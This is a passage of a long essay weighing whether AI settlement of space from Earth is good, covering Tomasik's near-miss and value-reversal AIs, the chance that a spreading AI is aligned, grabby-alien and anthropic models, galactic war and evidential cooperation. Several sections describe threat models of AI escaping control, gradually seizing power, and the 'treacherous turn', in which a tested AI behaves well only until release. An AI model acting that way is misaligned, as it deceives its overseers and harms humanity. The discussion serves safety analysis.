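The worst AI may be one that nearly shares our values, a case Tomasik calls a "near miss" on his website, Reducing Suffering. A paperclip maximiser has no special reason to create minds like ours, but an AI that cares about such minds would create them deliberately, so a mistake about what is good for them could do enormous harm.

In one of his examples, people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but it gets the design of their brains slightly wrong, and the creatures live with severe depression or anxiety. The conditions for suffering are easier to meet here than for a paperclip maximiser's workers, because the AI's goal is to create minds, and it tries to make them conscious since unconscious creatures can't be happy. If people have already lost control of the AI, nobody corrects the mistake.

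Tomasik's more extreme example is an AI that has a perfect mathematical description of human values but, because of a fault, minimises those values instead of maximising them. A more accurate description would make the result worse. Tomasik regards this as a toy case that engineers could guard against with simple checks. But people do make errors of this kind. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to warn colleagues that an email asking for a password change was illegitimate, but typed "legitimate" instead. The mistake let hackers into the campaign chairman's account and did more damage than a reply of gibberish would have.

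Even a tiny chance of such a reversal could matter to someone whose main aim is to reduce suffering. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain about a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that cares about suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, but a reversed one would create as much suffering as it could. On this calculation, which he calls simplistic, giving an AI a concern for suffering does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. Soares put the chance of a future about as bad as physically possible at roughly zero, but he rounded anything below 0.5% to zero, so his estimate allows for a probability almost 5,000 times Tomasik's threshold.

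Tomasik reasons that if nobody did any alignment research, a near miss would be very unlikely, because AIs would not be aimed at human values at all. Perfect research would also prevent near misses, so the risk is highest somewhere in between. Nobody knows whether more research would now move us towards that point or away from it. One commenter on a related discussion doubted that a wholly alien AI is as safe as this suggests, because it might also wipe out the people who would have worked to prevent suffering.

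Tomasik isn't sure that near misses are worse overall. An AI that had absorbed most human values might refuse to let anyone be tortured or eaten alive, while a paperclip maximiser would allow both in an experiment it found useful. A near miss might also misunderstand consciousness and create far fewer sentient minds than people would. His case for near misses being especially dangerous depends mostly on the rare ones that resemble a reversal.

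*The moral blind spot in AI governance* describes a risk from AI that follows our present values too closely. Those values give little priority to preventing intense suffering, and a powerful AI could make that neglect permanent. The resulting suffering counts in *M* if the AI's makers would reject the neglect on reflection, since the AI is then misaligned. If they would endorse it, the AI is aligned and the suffering lowers *G*.

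### An AI that never leaves Earth

An AI that kills everyone might not spread into space. How often this happens affects *q*, the chance that an AI that does spread is aligned. Tomasik thinks a very intelligent AI is unlikely to stay on Earth, because almost any goal gives it a reason to gather more resources. Even an AI that only wanted to stimulate its own reward signal might settle other star systems to defend itself against aliens, or to find out whether it could keep the signal going after the stars burn out.

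A better candidate is an AI that stops searching once it finds a good enough plan. If it considers simple plans before complicated ones, it might achieve its aim without leaving the solar system. Bostrom doubts this would reliably limit the AI. An AI that accepts any plan with a 95% chance of success might find one that uses whole galaxies and have no reason to look for a smaller one.

An AI could also destroy humanity without being able to survive alone. Releasing a deadly pathogen takes less skill than running mines, power stations and chip factories with no human help. Developers may train AIs to ignore the distant future or to place no value on their own survival, and an AI that kept those traits after escaping control might not expand. Tomasik thinks simpler weapons, such as swarms of armed drones, would be very unlikely to kill everyone, since some people would survive in submarines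 or shelters until the machines ran out of power. He considers self-spreading nanotechnology or engineered pathogens more plausible ways for technology to end humanity without then spreading beyond Earth.

The probability that an AI that spreads is aligned, *q*, is higher if some misaligned AIs don't spread. Suppose advanced AI has a 60% chance of being aligned, and every aligned AI spreads. If every misaligned AI also spreads, *q* is 0.6. If only half of them do, the other 20% of cases count as extinction without spreading, and *q* is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

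### Why published forecasts don't give *q*

Forecasters usually estimate the chance that AI takes over or that it kills everyone, and their answers range from a few per cent to near certainty. Even if they agreed, we could not subtract their figure from one to get *q*, because an AI can take over without killing everyone, or kill everyone without spreading. It might also gain control without a recognisable takeover. Tomasik imagines machines that begin as trading partners, put people out of business by being more productive, and slowly gain political power until they run the world. A forecaster asked about a violent seizure of power might not count this.

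People can also stay in control but never settle space, perhaps because they choose not to or because another disaster stops them. This makes a takeover less likely without making aligned settlement more likely.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of an AI takeover and expects the AI to spread in four out of five such cases. In the other 80% of futures, an aligned AI spreads 70% of the time, a misaligned one gradually gains control and spreads 10% of the time, and nothing spreads 20% of the time. Across all futures, an aligned AI spreads in 56% and a misaligned one in 24%, so *q* is 56/80, or 0.7. If a takeover leads to human extinction in a quarter of cases, as Ryan Greenblatt guesses, the forecaster's overall chance of extinction from a takeover is only 5%. Subtracting that from one would give 0.95, which is much too high for *q*.

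Tests of AI systems don't measure *q* directly either. A system that behaves well in the laboratory might share its makers' values, or it might behave well only because bad behaviour would prevent its release. Bostrom calls a later switch to bad behaviour the "treacherous turn". Tomasik thinks it may be the hardest problem in teaching machines morality, because the turn could follow a small update or just more time for the system to think about its situation. Good behaviour in weaker systems is still some evidence that the training works, but *q* depends on the AIs that eventually spread, which will probably be far more capable than any system tested so far.

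## Who would take the space instead, and what they would do with it

If no AI from Earth reaches a region of space, the region's expected value is *rO*, the replacement share multiplied by the value another civilisation would produce there. Nobody has found another civilisation, so we can only estimate both numbers indirectly. Estimates of *r* combine the fact that we see no aliens, a model of how civilisations arise and expand, and a rule for what we can infer from our own existence. People who agree on the first two but use different rules can arrive at a share near zero or near one.

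### Whether an empty sky should surprise us

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues about aliens, "Where are they?" Our galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one should have produced many civilisations, and we would expect to see signs of some of them. Yet the sky appears lifeless, and this conflict is called the Fermi paradox.

Scientists often estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, and how long a detectable civilisation lasts. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the Fermi paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor. They give a toy example with nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess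 for each is 0.1, so the chance of a civilisation around any one star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make life extremely rare.

Sandberg and colleagues did something similar with published estimates, picking a value for each factor at random from those that researchers had proposed. Half the results were above 100 civilisations in the galaxy, but 30% were below one, and 10% were so low that we would probably be alone in the observable universe. The true uncertainty is wider, because nobody knows how easily life begins. They think the fraction of suitable planets with life could be anywhere in a range of 200 orders of magnitude.

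If we are alone in the reachable universe, *r* is zero unless another species on Earth eventually builds a space-faring civilisation. But the Drake equation counts only civilisations that exist now, while *r* also depends on those that will arise over tens of billions of years. The calculation also doesn't use the fact that life arose here as evidence.

### Why humans seem to be early

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) began with a different puzzle. They think humans appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe.

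Their argument depends on "hard steps", stages in the evolution of advanced life that would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If life has to pass *n* such steps, its chance of passing them all within time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is about a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Small, dim stars called red dwarfs can burn for trillions of years, so if their planets can support advanced life, nearly all civilisations should appear around them in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life should arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

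"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" explains our early arrival with "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly, visibly change the space they control and prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there. If they will soon fill the universe, a civilisation like ours can only arise early. The model's best fit implies that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. In that case *r* is close to one, since they would eventually take nearly all the space that Earth's AI left unclaimed.

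We might fail to see such neighbours because they move almost as fast as the light that would reveal them. Suppose a civilisation a billion light-years away starts expanding towards us at 90% of the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, its light reaches us after a billion years and its probes arrive only about 110 million years later. If it expanded at half the speed of light, we would have a billion years to see it coming. So if expansion is fast, most civilisations that look at the sky will see no others, even when some are on their way.

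The neighbours might also be hard to see however fast they expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without giving off much detectable energy, so an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence against them than it seems. If so, Earth's AI might find less free space than these models predict, and others might be closer to the free space it did find.

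### What our own existence tells us

Suppose civilisations appear once for every 10²⁰ stars under one theory and once for every 10³⁰ stars under another. The observable universe has about 10²² stars, so the first theory predicts around 100 civilisations in it, while under the second we are almost certainly alone in it. But under either theory, the whole universe may be so large that a civilisation exactly like ours exists somewhere, so it isn't obvious whether our existence is evidence for the first theory.

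Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, or from some chosen group of them. Both theories predict that someone like us exists, so our existence alone doesn't favour either. Under the self-indication assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all possible observers. The first theory predicts 10¹⁰ times as many observers like us, so its odds relative to the second rise by a factor of 10¹⁰.

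We see no sign of other civilisations in the sky, which limits how common they can be. If civilisations appeared once for every 10¹⁰ stars, there would be a trillion of them in the observable universe, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us by now. Within that limit, the self-indication assumption favours the view that civilisations are about as common as they can be without making our empty sky too unlikely.

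Finnveden estimated that a civilisation expanding between galaxies could have reached ours by now from any of about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ planets. Finnveden's median estimate, which accounts for the empty sky and the self-indication assumption, was that about 4 in 10¹⁷ planets produce such a civilisation. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 0.7 expected visitors, and a chance of about 50% that none would have come. If such civilisations were much more common, it would be surprising that none had reached us.

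Finnveden then simulated civilisations spreading at 80% of the speed of light. On average, others had already taken 95% of the reachable universe by the time probes from Earth arrived. According to the article's summary, others would eventually reach about 70% of the remaining 5% if Earth's settlers never came. Only the 70% is an estimate of *r*, because Earth's AI could not settle the 95% already taken. The 95% affects how much is at stake, but not whether spreading is good.

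At the median estimate of how common civilisations are, Earth's probes would be first to only 0.5% of the space they could reach, and if they never came, others would eventually take almost all of that. The average share is larger because life might be rarer. Earth's settlers would then get far more space, and more of it would stay empty without them.

The result hardly depends on how fast probes travel, as long as they can regain speed along the way. If all probes were faster, civilisations could have reached us from a larger volume, so the empty sky would mean fewer planets produce them. But each civilisation would also expand through a larger volume, and the two effects cancel. Other changes to the model, such as when habitable planets form, gave shares of about 50 to 80%.

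The self-indication assumption has strange consequences of its own. Someone who accepts it can become almost certain that life is common without observing another planet. It also implies that most civilisations probably never leave their solar systems, since the universe has room for far more civilisations like ours if none of them expands. Finnveden set that possibility aside because Earth's AI wouldn't be able to settle distant space in that case either, so little would be at stake.

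### How much the choice of rule changes

Tristan Cook compared several rules in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022). His prior estimates roughly matched those of Sandberg and colleagues, who by Cook's account gave a 38% chance that fewer than one civilisation now exists in the observable universe. The model then accounted for when humans appeared, how long Earth stays habitable, and the absence of visible grabby civilisations.

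Cook also tried anthropic decision theory, in which each person chooses as if for all their exact copies across the universe. Theories that imply more copies therefore have more influence on the choice, though our existence isn't treated as extra evidence that life is common. For a total utilitarian, this leads to the same decisions as the self-indication assumption. The table shows the probability that we are alone in the observable universe under each rule, except that the figures for anthropic decision theory are the weight to give that possibility in a decision.

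| Rule | Middle prior | More optimistic and more pessimistic priors about life |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| Anthropic decision theory, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Anthropic decision theory, average utilitarian | 89% | 70% and 94% |
| Self-sampling assumption, comparing us with civilisations at our stage | 85% | 64% and 92% |

Average utilitarians should mostly plan for an empty universe, because an extra civilisation from Earth affects the average less when the universe is full of others. Total utilitarians should instead plan for a crowded universe. So the choice of moral standard affects *r* as well as the value of what each civilisation does.

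The last row conflicts with the conclusion of Hanson and colleagues, who in effect use the same rule. Cook thinks they change the comparison halfway through. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but conclude that we are early by comparing us with every civilisation, including those on planets that last far longer. If we compare ourselves with every civilisation throughout, we don't need a deadline to explain our early arrival, because there could be few hard steps, or planets around long-lived stars could be barren.

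To use invented numbers, if long-lived planets are barren, there might be ten civilisations in all, five of them as early as ours. If those planets support life and nobody is grabby, there might be a thousand, again with five as early as ours. The self-sampling assumption favours the first case by 100 to 1, because half of its civilisations are early, compared with one in 200 in the second. But grabby civilisations could also reduce the thousand to ten by setting a deadline after which no others can arise, and this would explain our early arrival just as well. The choice between barren planets and a deadline therefore depends on how plausible each seemed before we considered how early we are.

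Hanson and colleagues object that barren planets explain our early arrival only if advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. Life on ocean worlds, for instance, would avoid many of the dangers that might make planets around red dwarfs uninhabitable. Astronomers could help settle this. Cook finds that someone certain that long-lived planets can support advanced life should expect grabby civilisations even under the self-sampling assumption.

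### Why the decision theory matters

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché (2025) uses the name "civ-saturation hypothesis" for the claim that others would take most of the space anyway. Riché tested it in a follow-up essay, using results from Finnveden and Cook. By measuring a chart in Cook's report, Riché found that others would never reach about 16% of the space Earth's settlers would take, which gives the replacement share of 0.84. Finnveden's model gives the more conservative 0.64.

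Both figures assume a weak version of evidential decision theory, in which a person's choice is evidence only about the choices of exact copies. On a purely causal view, which counts only the effects of a person's own act, Riché puts the share at most at 50% with Cook's model and at most at 1% with Finnveden's.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two kinds of universe are equally likely. The sparse kind has one copy of Earth, whose settlers would get 100 units of space that nobody else would ever reach. The crowded kind has 1,000 copies of Earth. Settlers from each copy would get only 20 units, and if they never came, others would take 18 of those.

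Someone who counts only the effects of their own act expects Earth to get (100 + 20)/2 = 60 units, of which others would otherwise take 18/2 = 9, so their replacement share is 15%. Someone who treats their choice as settling what every copy does counts 20,000 units in the crowded universe instead of 20. They expect 10,050 units, of which others would otherwise take 9,000, so their replacement share is about 90%. Both agree on the facts of each universe, but the second person gives far more weight to the crowded one.

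The self-indication assumption can produce a high share without evidential decision theory. Someone who accepts it would judge the crowded universe 1,000 times as likely as the sparse one, and would get the same 90% by counting only their own Earth. So the low estimates apply to people who reject both ideas. The high estimates also depend on the universe being large enough to contain exact copies. A finite universe that can vary in infinitely many small ways might contain none.

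Riché thinks that people who are unsure about decision theory should still use the high estimates. Our choices matter much more if they settle what an enormous number of copies do than if they affect only one Earth, so even a small chance that evidential reasoning is correct could dominate the calculation. But this argument has the same weakness as taking expected values across moral theories, because it needs a single scale to compare the stakes under both decision theories.

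Riché cites a figure of 64% from Finnveden, while the summary of Finnveden's article gives about 70%. The 64% comes from the main simulation. Finnveden also modelled a case in which planets form later, where the share rises to 81%, and an early case where it falls to 49%. Anthropic reasoning gives the late case about 7.5 times as much weight as the main one, and the main one about 6 times as much as the early one. The summary's rounder figure probably allows for these variations. For example, if the late and early cases each have a 10% probability before this weighting and the main case has 80%, the weighted average is 72%. Riché's 64% is therefore a cautious reading of the same findings.

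### Another species on Earth, and arriving late

Models of aliens leave out the possibility that another species on Earth replaces us. Earth should stay habitable for another one or two billion years, which might be long enough for another technological species to evolve. In a 2023 comment that Riché quotes, MacAskill wrote that someone could reasonably put the chance of this at 90%, and the chance that aliens would settle the space at 90% too. If the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that neither happens. Toby Ord replied that he thought we were more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

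Mogensen doubted that Earth would produce a replacement. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion that Toby Tremlett hosted in March 2025, Mogensen suggested that evolution may rarely produce technological culture that builds up over generations. Eyes and wings evolved several times on Earth, but we know of only one species that developed advanced technology.

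A possible successor species matters most to people who expect few aliens. Suppose there is a 20% chance of one, and that it would take all the space humanity would have taken. If the expected share of that space taken by aliens alone is 0.1, including the successor raises the total expected share to 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.28. If the share for aliens alone is 0.84, the total rises only to 0.87.

The successors would reach less space than we could because they would set out later. Finnveden estimates that a civilisation that set out five billion years ago could have reached 2.7 times the volume we can, and that one setting out ten billion years from now will reach only 15% as much as we can. Both figures imply a loss of about 18% per billion years of delay. A species that took 100 million years to replace us would therefore lose only about 2% of the volume, unless neighbouring civilisations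 took more in the meantime.

Aliens might take much longer to arrive. Using one of Cook's scenarios, Riché guessed that they could take 40 billion years or more to reach some regions. Stars like the Sun burn for about ten billion years, so many would be dead by then, although some stars in distant galaxies would also die before Earth's probes arrived.

Riché allowed for this with rough estimates, giving a 50% chance that the most useful resources are ones that decay slowly or hardly at all, such as dark matter or gas that hasn't formed stars, and a 20% chance that stars matter most but a later species on Earth soon replaces us. In the remaining 30% of cases, delay might waste about 20% of the resources. The average loss is then 0.3 × 20%, or 6%, which lowers the replacement share from 0.84 to 0.79. If only stars are useful and Earth produces no successor, the full 20% is lost and the share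 falls to 0.67. Nobody knows how to get useful energy from dark matter, so 0.67 may be closer to the truth.

### Whether others would use the space as well as we would

Riché starts from the idea that Earth is probably typical. According to the civ-similarity hypothesis, if we know nothing that sets our civilisation apart, we should expect it to produce about as much value from the same resources as any other. Riché speculates that other civilisations would produce 95 to 99% as much as ours.

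One reason for such a high figure is that space-faring civilisations may resemble each other more than aliens in general do. Most space will go to whichever kinds of life spread early and often, and Riché expects these to be based on carbon and water, on planets similar to Earth in many ways. These civilisations would probably come from social species, because a solitary animal could hardly develop rockets and computers. They might also have evolved something like pain and pleasure, and a tendency to help relatives and return favours. Even the individuals with the most influence over the first powerful AI might be similar, since they would have gone through similar contests for money and power.

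The other reason is that even if aliens differed from us, we could hardly predict how the difference would affect a galaxy a billion years later. Someone who thinks humans would do better has to identify an unusual human trait and show that it would still matter then.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, by contrast, expect other civilisations to be worse by our standards, because what we would value on reflection probably depends on human brains and culture. An invented example shows how this can lower the 95% estimate. Suppose every civilisation has a 50% chance of aligning its AI, an aligned AI from Earth produces 1 unit of value, and a misaligned AI produces none. The expected value from Earth is then 0.5. Suppose also that an alien civilisation has a 20% chance of wanting things that we find worthless, and otherwise does as well as we would. Its expected value is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is 80% of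 ours. To get to 95%, the chance of worthless alien goals would have to be 5%.

The humans who control Earth's AI might also want things that the rest of us find worthless. If the chance of that is 20% as well, the two civilisations are equal again. So we should compare aliens with whoever would actually decide what Earth's AI does, not with our own ideals. A dictator with unlimited power might be further from those ideals than a cooperative alien society. Aliens would also have more reason to agree with us if there are moral truths that any careful thinker would discover, since they could reach the same ones.

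The evidence from Earth's animals is mixed. Riché quotes Brian Tomasik, who suggests that humans are unusually compassionate, so a species that replaced us would plausibly be less compassionate, especially if it were more like chimpanzees than bonobos. Riché also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who points out that humans are unusually prone to planned aggression for primates, and have committed genocide and built factory farms. DiGiovanni doubts that arguments on either side can be robust when we know of only one species that might settle space.

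Even a more compassionate civilisation might cause more suffering if it created more minds. Aliens who created less happiness than humans might also create less suffering. So someone who thinks aliens would create 10% as much happiness as humans shouldn't conclude that *O* is 10% of *G* without also estimating how much suffering the aliens would create.

Buhler (2023), in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, argues that people should study these questions directly. Whether we should want humans to be the ones who settle space depends on what the other settlers would want, but Buhler knew of nobody studying this. He thinks predicting alien values may be no harder than modelling how fast aliens would expand, which several researchers have already tried. Biologists also have theories about which traits evolution would produce on other planets, although they have mostly not considered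 moral preferences.

One commenter replied that the work has little practical importance, because any superintelligent AI that met aliens would be far better than us at predicting their values. That is a good reason to leave the details of an encounter to the AI. But before such an AI exists, people have to decide how much effort to put into preventing extinction. It is less clear that the research would change their minds. *what can we say about the cosmic host*, a post from March 2026 about whether advanced civilisations would share norms, says that assumptions about alien expansion and convergent ways of thinking still need better support.

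### Whether being able to steer Earth's future makes it special

At the 2025 symposium, Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, called the civ-similarity hypothesis implausible because he has some control over what humans do and none over what aliens do. He argued that if he can steer humanity towards the futures he judges best, he should expect humanity's future to be better than the aliens'. Riché replied that the hypothesis compares the total value we expect from each civilisation, whereas John was describing how much difference an action could make.

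MacAskill thought the two were harder to separate. If people could raise or lower the expected value of Earth's civilisation, *V*, by working together, it seems arbitrary to assume that an alien civilisation is worth exactly *V* instead of the higher or lower value. He suggested comparing our prospects with those of a civilisation picked at random, which might be better or worse. Riché replied that the choice among these values probably doesn't matter much if they differ by less than 1%. The difference might become large only if we were much more certain about the effects of our actions, for instance if we were choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI.

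The size of the effect seems to decide the question. If Earth and an average alien civilisation are both worth 0.5, and one reader's work can raise Earth's value to 0.501, the alien civilisation is still worth 99.8% as much as Earth. If a large movement could raise Earth's value to 0.8, the alien civilisation would be worth only 62.5% as much, provided that nothing similar happens elsewhere.

But other civilisations may have their own reformers, and an estimate of *O* should already include what they achieve. Being able to steer makes Earth special only if our reformers are more likely to succeed than theirs, or if theirs want something we value less. John could accept Riché's claim that Earth is typical in most ways and still prefer human settlement, because the people steering it would be more likely to share his values.

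### When it hardly matters whether Earth's civilisation spreads

Riché defines the existence neutrality hypothesis as the claim that changing humanity's chance of creating a space-faring civilisation matters much less than improving that civilisation if we create one. The hypothesis combines civ-saturation, the idea that others would take most of the space, with civ-similarity, the idea that they would use it about as well. If both are true, little value is lost when nothing spreads from Earth.

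We can measure how far this is true by dividing the value expected without Earth's civilisation by the value expected with it. In the notation used earlier, the ratio is

*rO*/(*qG* + (1 − *q*)*M*)

Riché took the replacement share of 84% and assumed that others would produce 90% as much value from the same resources, which is a little more cautious than the guess of 95 to 99%. Multiplying the two gives 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.756, or about 75%. This assumes the two estimates are uncorrelated, which would be wrong if, for example, civilisations in crowded universes waste more on rivalry. If Earth's future is good on average, spreading from Earth then adds only about a quarter of the value it would add if the space would otherwise stay empty.

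The table shows how the ratio changes with other inputs. Its rows use Riché's cautious and best estimates and a low share of 0.1, which someone with a purely causal view might accept.

| Replacement share | Others do half as well as Earth | Others do 90% as well | Others do 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.01 |

The ratio is above one only in the bottom right corner, where spreading from Earth does slightly more harm than good. The table assumes that Earth's future has positive expected value. If both futures are equally bad per unit of space, a ratio of 0.84 means that extinction prevents only 16% of the harm, because others will cause the rest.

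Even if the ratio were close to one, a particular AI from Earth could still be much better or worse than the alternative. Suppose an aligned AI produces 1 unit, a misaligned AI produces nothing, and each is equally likely, so the average is 0.5. With Riché's inputs, others would produce 0.378 units in the same region. An aligned AI would then improve on the alternative by 0.622, and a misaligned one would make things worse by 0.378. The average gain is only 0.122 because the possible loss partly offsets the possible gain.

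## How Earth's AI could help or harm civilisations elsewhere

The break-even formula still leaves out what settlers would do to civilisations outside their own region of space, and to anyone already living inside it. Let *E*₁ be that effect for an aligned AI from Earth, *E*₂ for a misaligned one, and *E*₃ for whoever else would take the region, each measured per unit of space they hold. The gain from having Earth's AI spread there becomes

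*q*(*G* + *E*₁) + (1 − *q*)(*M* + *E*₂) − *r*(*O* + *E*₃)

Empty space doesn't affect anyone, so it adds no term. We also don't need a term for the space that neighbours lose to Earth's AI, because *rO* already accounts for what they would have done with it.

With *G* at 1, *M* at 0, *O* at 0.5 and a replacement share of 0.84, the break-even chance of alignment was 0.42. If an aligned AI would do its neighbours 0.05 units of good and a misaligned AI would do them 0.2 units of harm, the break-even chance would rise to 0.50. But anyone else who took the region could affect its neighbours too. If they did those neighbours 0.1 units of harm, the break-even chance would fall to 0.43.

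### Whether war between galaxies would pay

Two expanding civilisations might stop where they meet. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) derives the border between two civilisations that neither share resources nor fight over them. The border is a hyperboloid, a surface that curves around the civilisation that started expanding later and leaves it with less space.

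Whether such a border would last depends on whether either side would gain by attacking across it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, writing as Beren (2025), imagined a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are about 2.5 million light-years apart. Each galaxy has a civilisation that uses the energy of all the galaxy's stars and has nothing left to invent. The two are about equally strong, and neither can break the known laws of physics.

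Lasers powered by whole stars could destroy a planet almost at once and without warning. But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the attacker has to predict five million years of the target's movement. This is easy if the target is a star, but nearly impossible if it is a habitat that keeps changing course at random. Projectiles can steer as they approach. However, one that travels at 90% of the speed of light arrives more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch, and the defender only needs to push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it did. An invasion fleet would have to carry fuel for braking, and its exhaust would be visible for thousands of years before it arrived.

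Beren concludes that the attacker would probably use more resources than it could gain by taking the other galaxy. Wiblin, discussing this analysis for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, infers that the universe will probably end up stably divided, with each galaxy kept by whoever settles it first. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would make more of them by converting its own galaxy than by invading the next one.

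This judgement is about prepared, evenly matched civilisations, and comes from someone who says he is not a physicist. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on interstellar deterrence, assumes that no defence is certain to work every time. But an attacker might fail to destroy everything the victim could strike back with, and a war between galaxies would be visible to other civilisations, which might intervene.

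If space does favour defence, better neighbours could not take galaxies back from a misaligned AI, and an aligned AI could not stop a cruel neighbour by force. The initial race for space would then matter even more. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, found that when two groups of the same species race to settle the universe and can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources completely shuts out the other. So if an aligned AI and a misaligned AI with more resources both set out from Earth, the aligned one might get almost none of distant space.

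### When neighbours would prefer empty space

An AI from Earth would be worse for neighbouring civilisations than empty space if it harmed them more than they gained from dealing with it. They could gain even across millions of light-years, by exchanging information with the AI or by agreeing that each side will do something at home that the other values. Suppose a neighbour runs painful experiments that are worth 1 unit to it, and an aligned AI would value ending them at 10. If the neighbour stops the experiments and the AI gives up 2 units to do something the neighbour values at 3, the neighbour gains 2 overall and the AI gains 8. Trust would be the main difficulty, because each side would wait millions of years to see whether the other had kept its promise.

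Young civilisations would be in the most danger. Millidge's defender survives because it is spread out and moving, but a species on a single planet is an easy target. *MAD with Aliens?* argues that a star-faring civilisation with no retaliation to fear has little need to exterminate planet-bound ones. That removes one motive for killing them, but an AI might still dismantle an inhabited planet for its materials. On the total view, the deaths would be a small part of the loss, because a galaxy could hold a far larger population than one planet. The larger part would be the civilisation they might have built, which *rO* already includes.

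Even in peacetime, a mature neighbouring civilisation might lose resources to defence. Millidge accepts that scattering a civilisation across moving habitats wastes some energy compared with building around stars. If an AI that held one galaxy caused the owners of ten others to devote an extra 1% of their resources to defence, they would together lose a tenth of a galaxy's output. An AI that hated its neighbours might also attack them even if it lost more than it gained.

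Distance gives no protection against threats like the one in the earlier example, where someone threatens to torture animals unless an animal lover pays. An AI could make such a threat from within its own territory, and the most vulnerable neighbours would be those that care what happens outside their borders.

### Cooperation without contact

Most civilisations in a large universe would be too far away for Earth's AI ever to reach. Evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, is the idea that we can cooperate with some of them anyway. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. If both cooperate they get 2 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does.

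Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you in an identical room. Your copy will almost certainly make the same choice as you, so you can expect 2 points if you cooperate and 1 if you defect. Cooperating is therefore the right choice under evidential decision theory, but defecting is right under causal decision theory because your choice has no effect on your copy's. The evidential argument can also work with an imperfect copy. If it matches your choice with probability *p*, you can expect 2*p* points from cooperating and *p* + 3(1 − *p*) from defecting, so cooperating is better when *p* is above 75%.

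With more players, a weaker link between their choices is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) describes a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which 20 people who think alike each choose between taking $5 and giving $2 to every other player. Each player gets $5 if everyone takes and $38 if everyone gives. For someone who reasons evidentially, giving is worthwhile if their own choice to give is evidence that each of the others is at least 13 percentage points more likely to give.

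Oesterheld argues that a large universe puts us in a similar game, where the payoffs are measured by each player's values instead of in money. You might care only about reducing suffering and live in a world where little suffering is left. You could do 1 more unit of good by your own standards, or 100 units by the standards of people elsewhere who also value art, science and happy lives. On a distant planet, someone who cares mainly about art might live in a world that is already full of it, but where many beings suffer whom she could easily help. If she reasons as you do, your decision to serve her values is evidence that she will serve yours, and you both do better than if you had ignored each other's values.

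Helping someone who could never repay you is still evidence that agents in your position elsewhere are helping someone like you. In Oesterheld's simplest calculation, *n* agents with unrelated goals all make the same choice. Each can produce *b* units for its own values, or *h* units for each of *k* agents picked at random. If everyone helps, each agent can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *h* = *kh* units, so helping is better whenever *kh* is greater than *b*, however many agents there are. Each agent should therefore give the others' values as much weight as its own.

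### How much weight distant civilisations should get

Real agents would be much less alike than that. *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* (Finnveden, 2023) models a choice between producing *x* units for our own values and 1 unit for the values of a civilisation picked at random. Let *v* be how much a civilisation's values overlap with ours, from 0 to 1, and let *f* be the average of *v*. Without ECL, helping the random civilisation is worth *f* to us, so we should do it if *x* is less than *f*.

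With ECL, our choice also makes each civilisation more likely to choose the same way. Call the increase in probability *c*, which differs from one civilisation to another. If we help ourselves, a civilisation that follows suit produces *x* units for its own values, which we value at *xv*. If we help a random civilisation, one that follows suit does the same, which we value at *f*. Adding over all civilisations, we should help the random one if

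*x* < *f* × (sum of *c*)/(sum of *cv*)

The fraction after *f* is how many times more we should value benefits to distant civilisations because of ECL. Finnveden rewrites it as

1 + ((1 − *f*)/*f*) × (*b*/*a*)

Here *a* is our average influence on civilisations, weighted by how far they share our values, and *b* is the same average weighted by how far they don't. (This *b* is unrelated to Oesterheld's.) The ratio *b*/*a* is low if our choices are evidence mainly about agents who already share our values.

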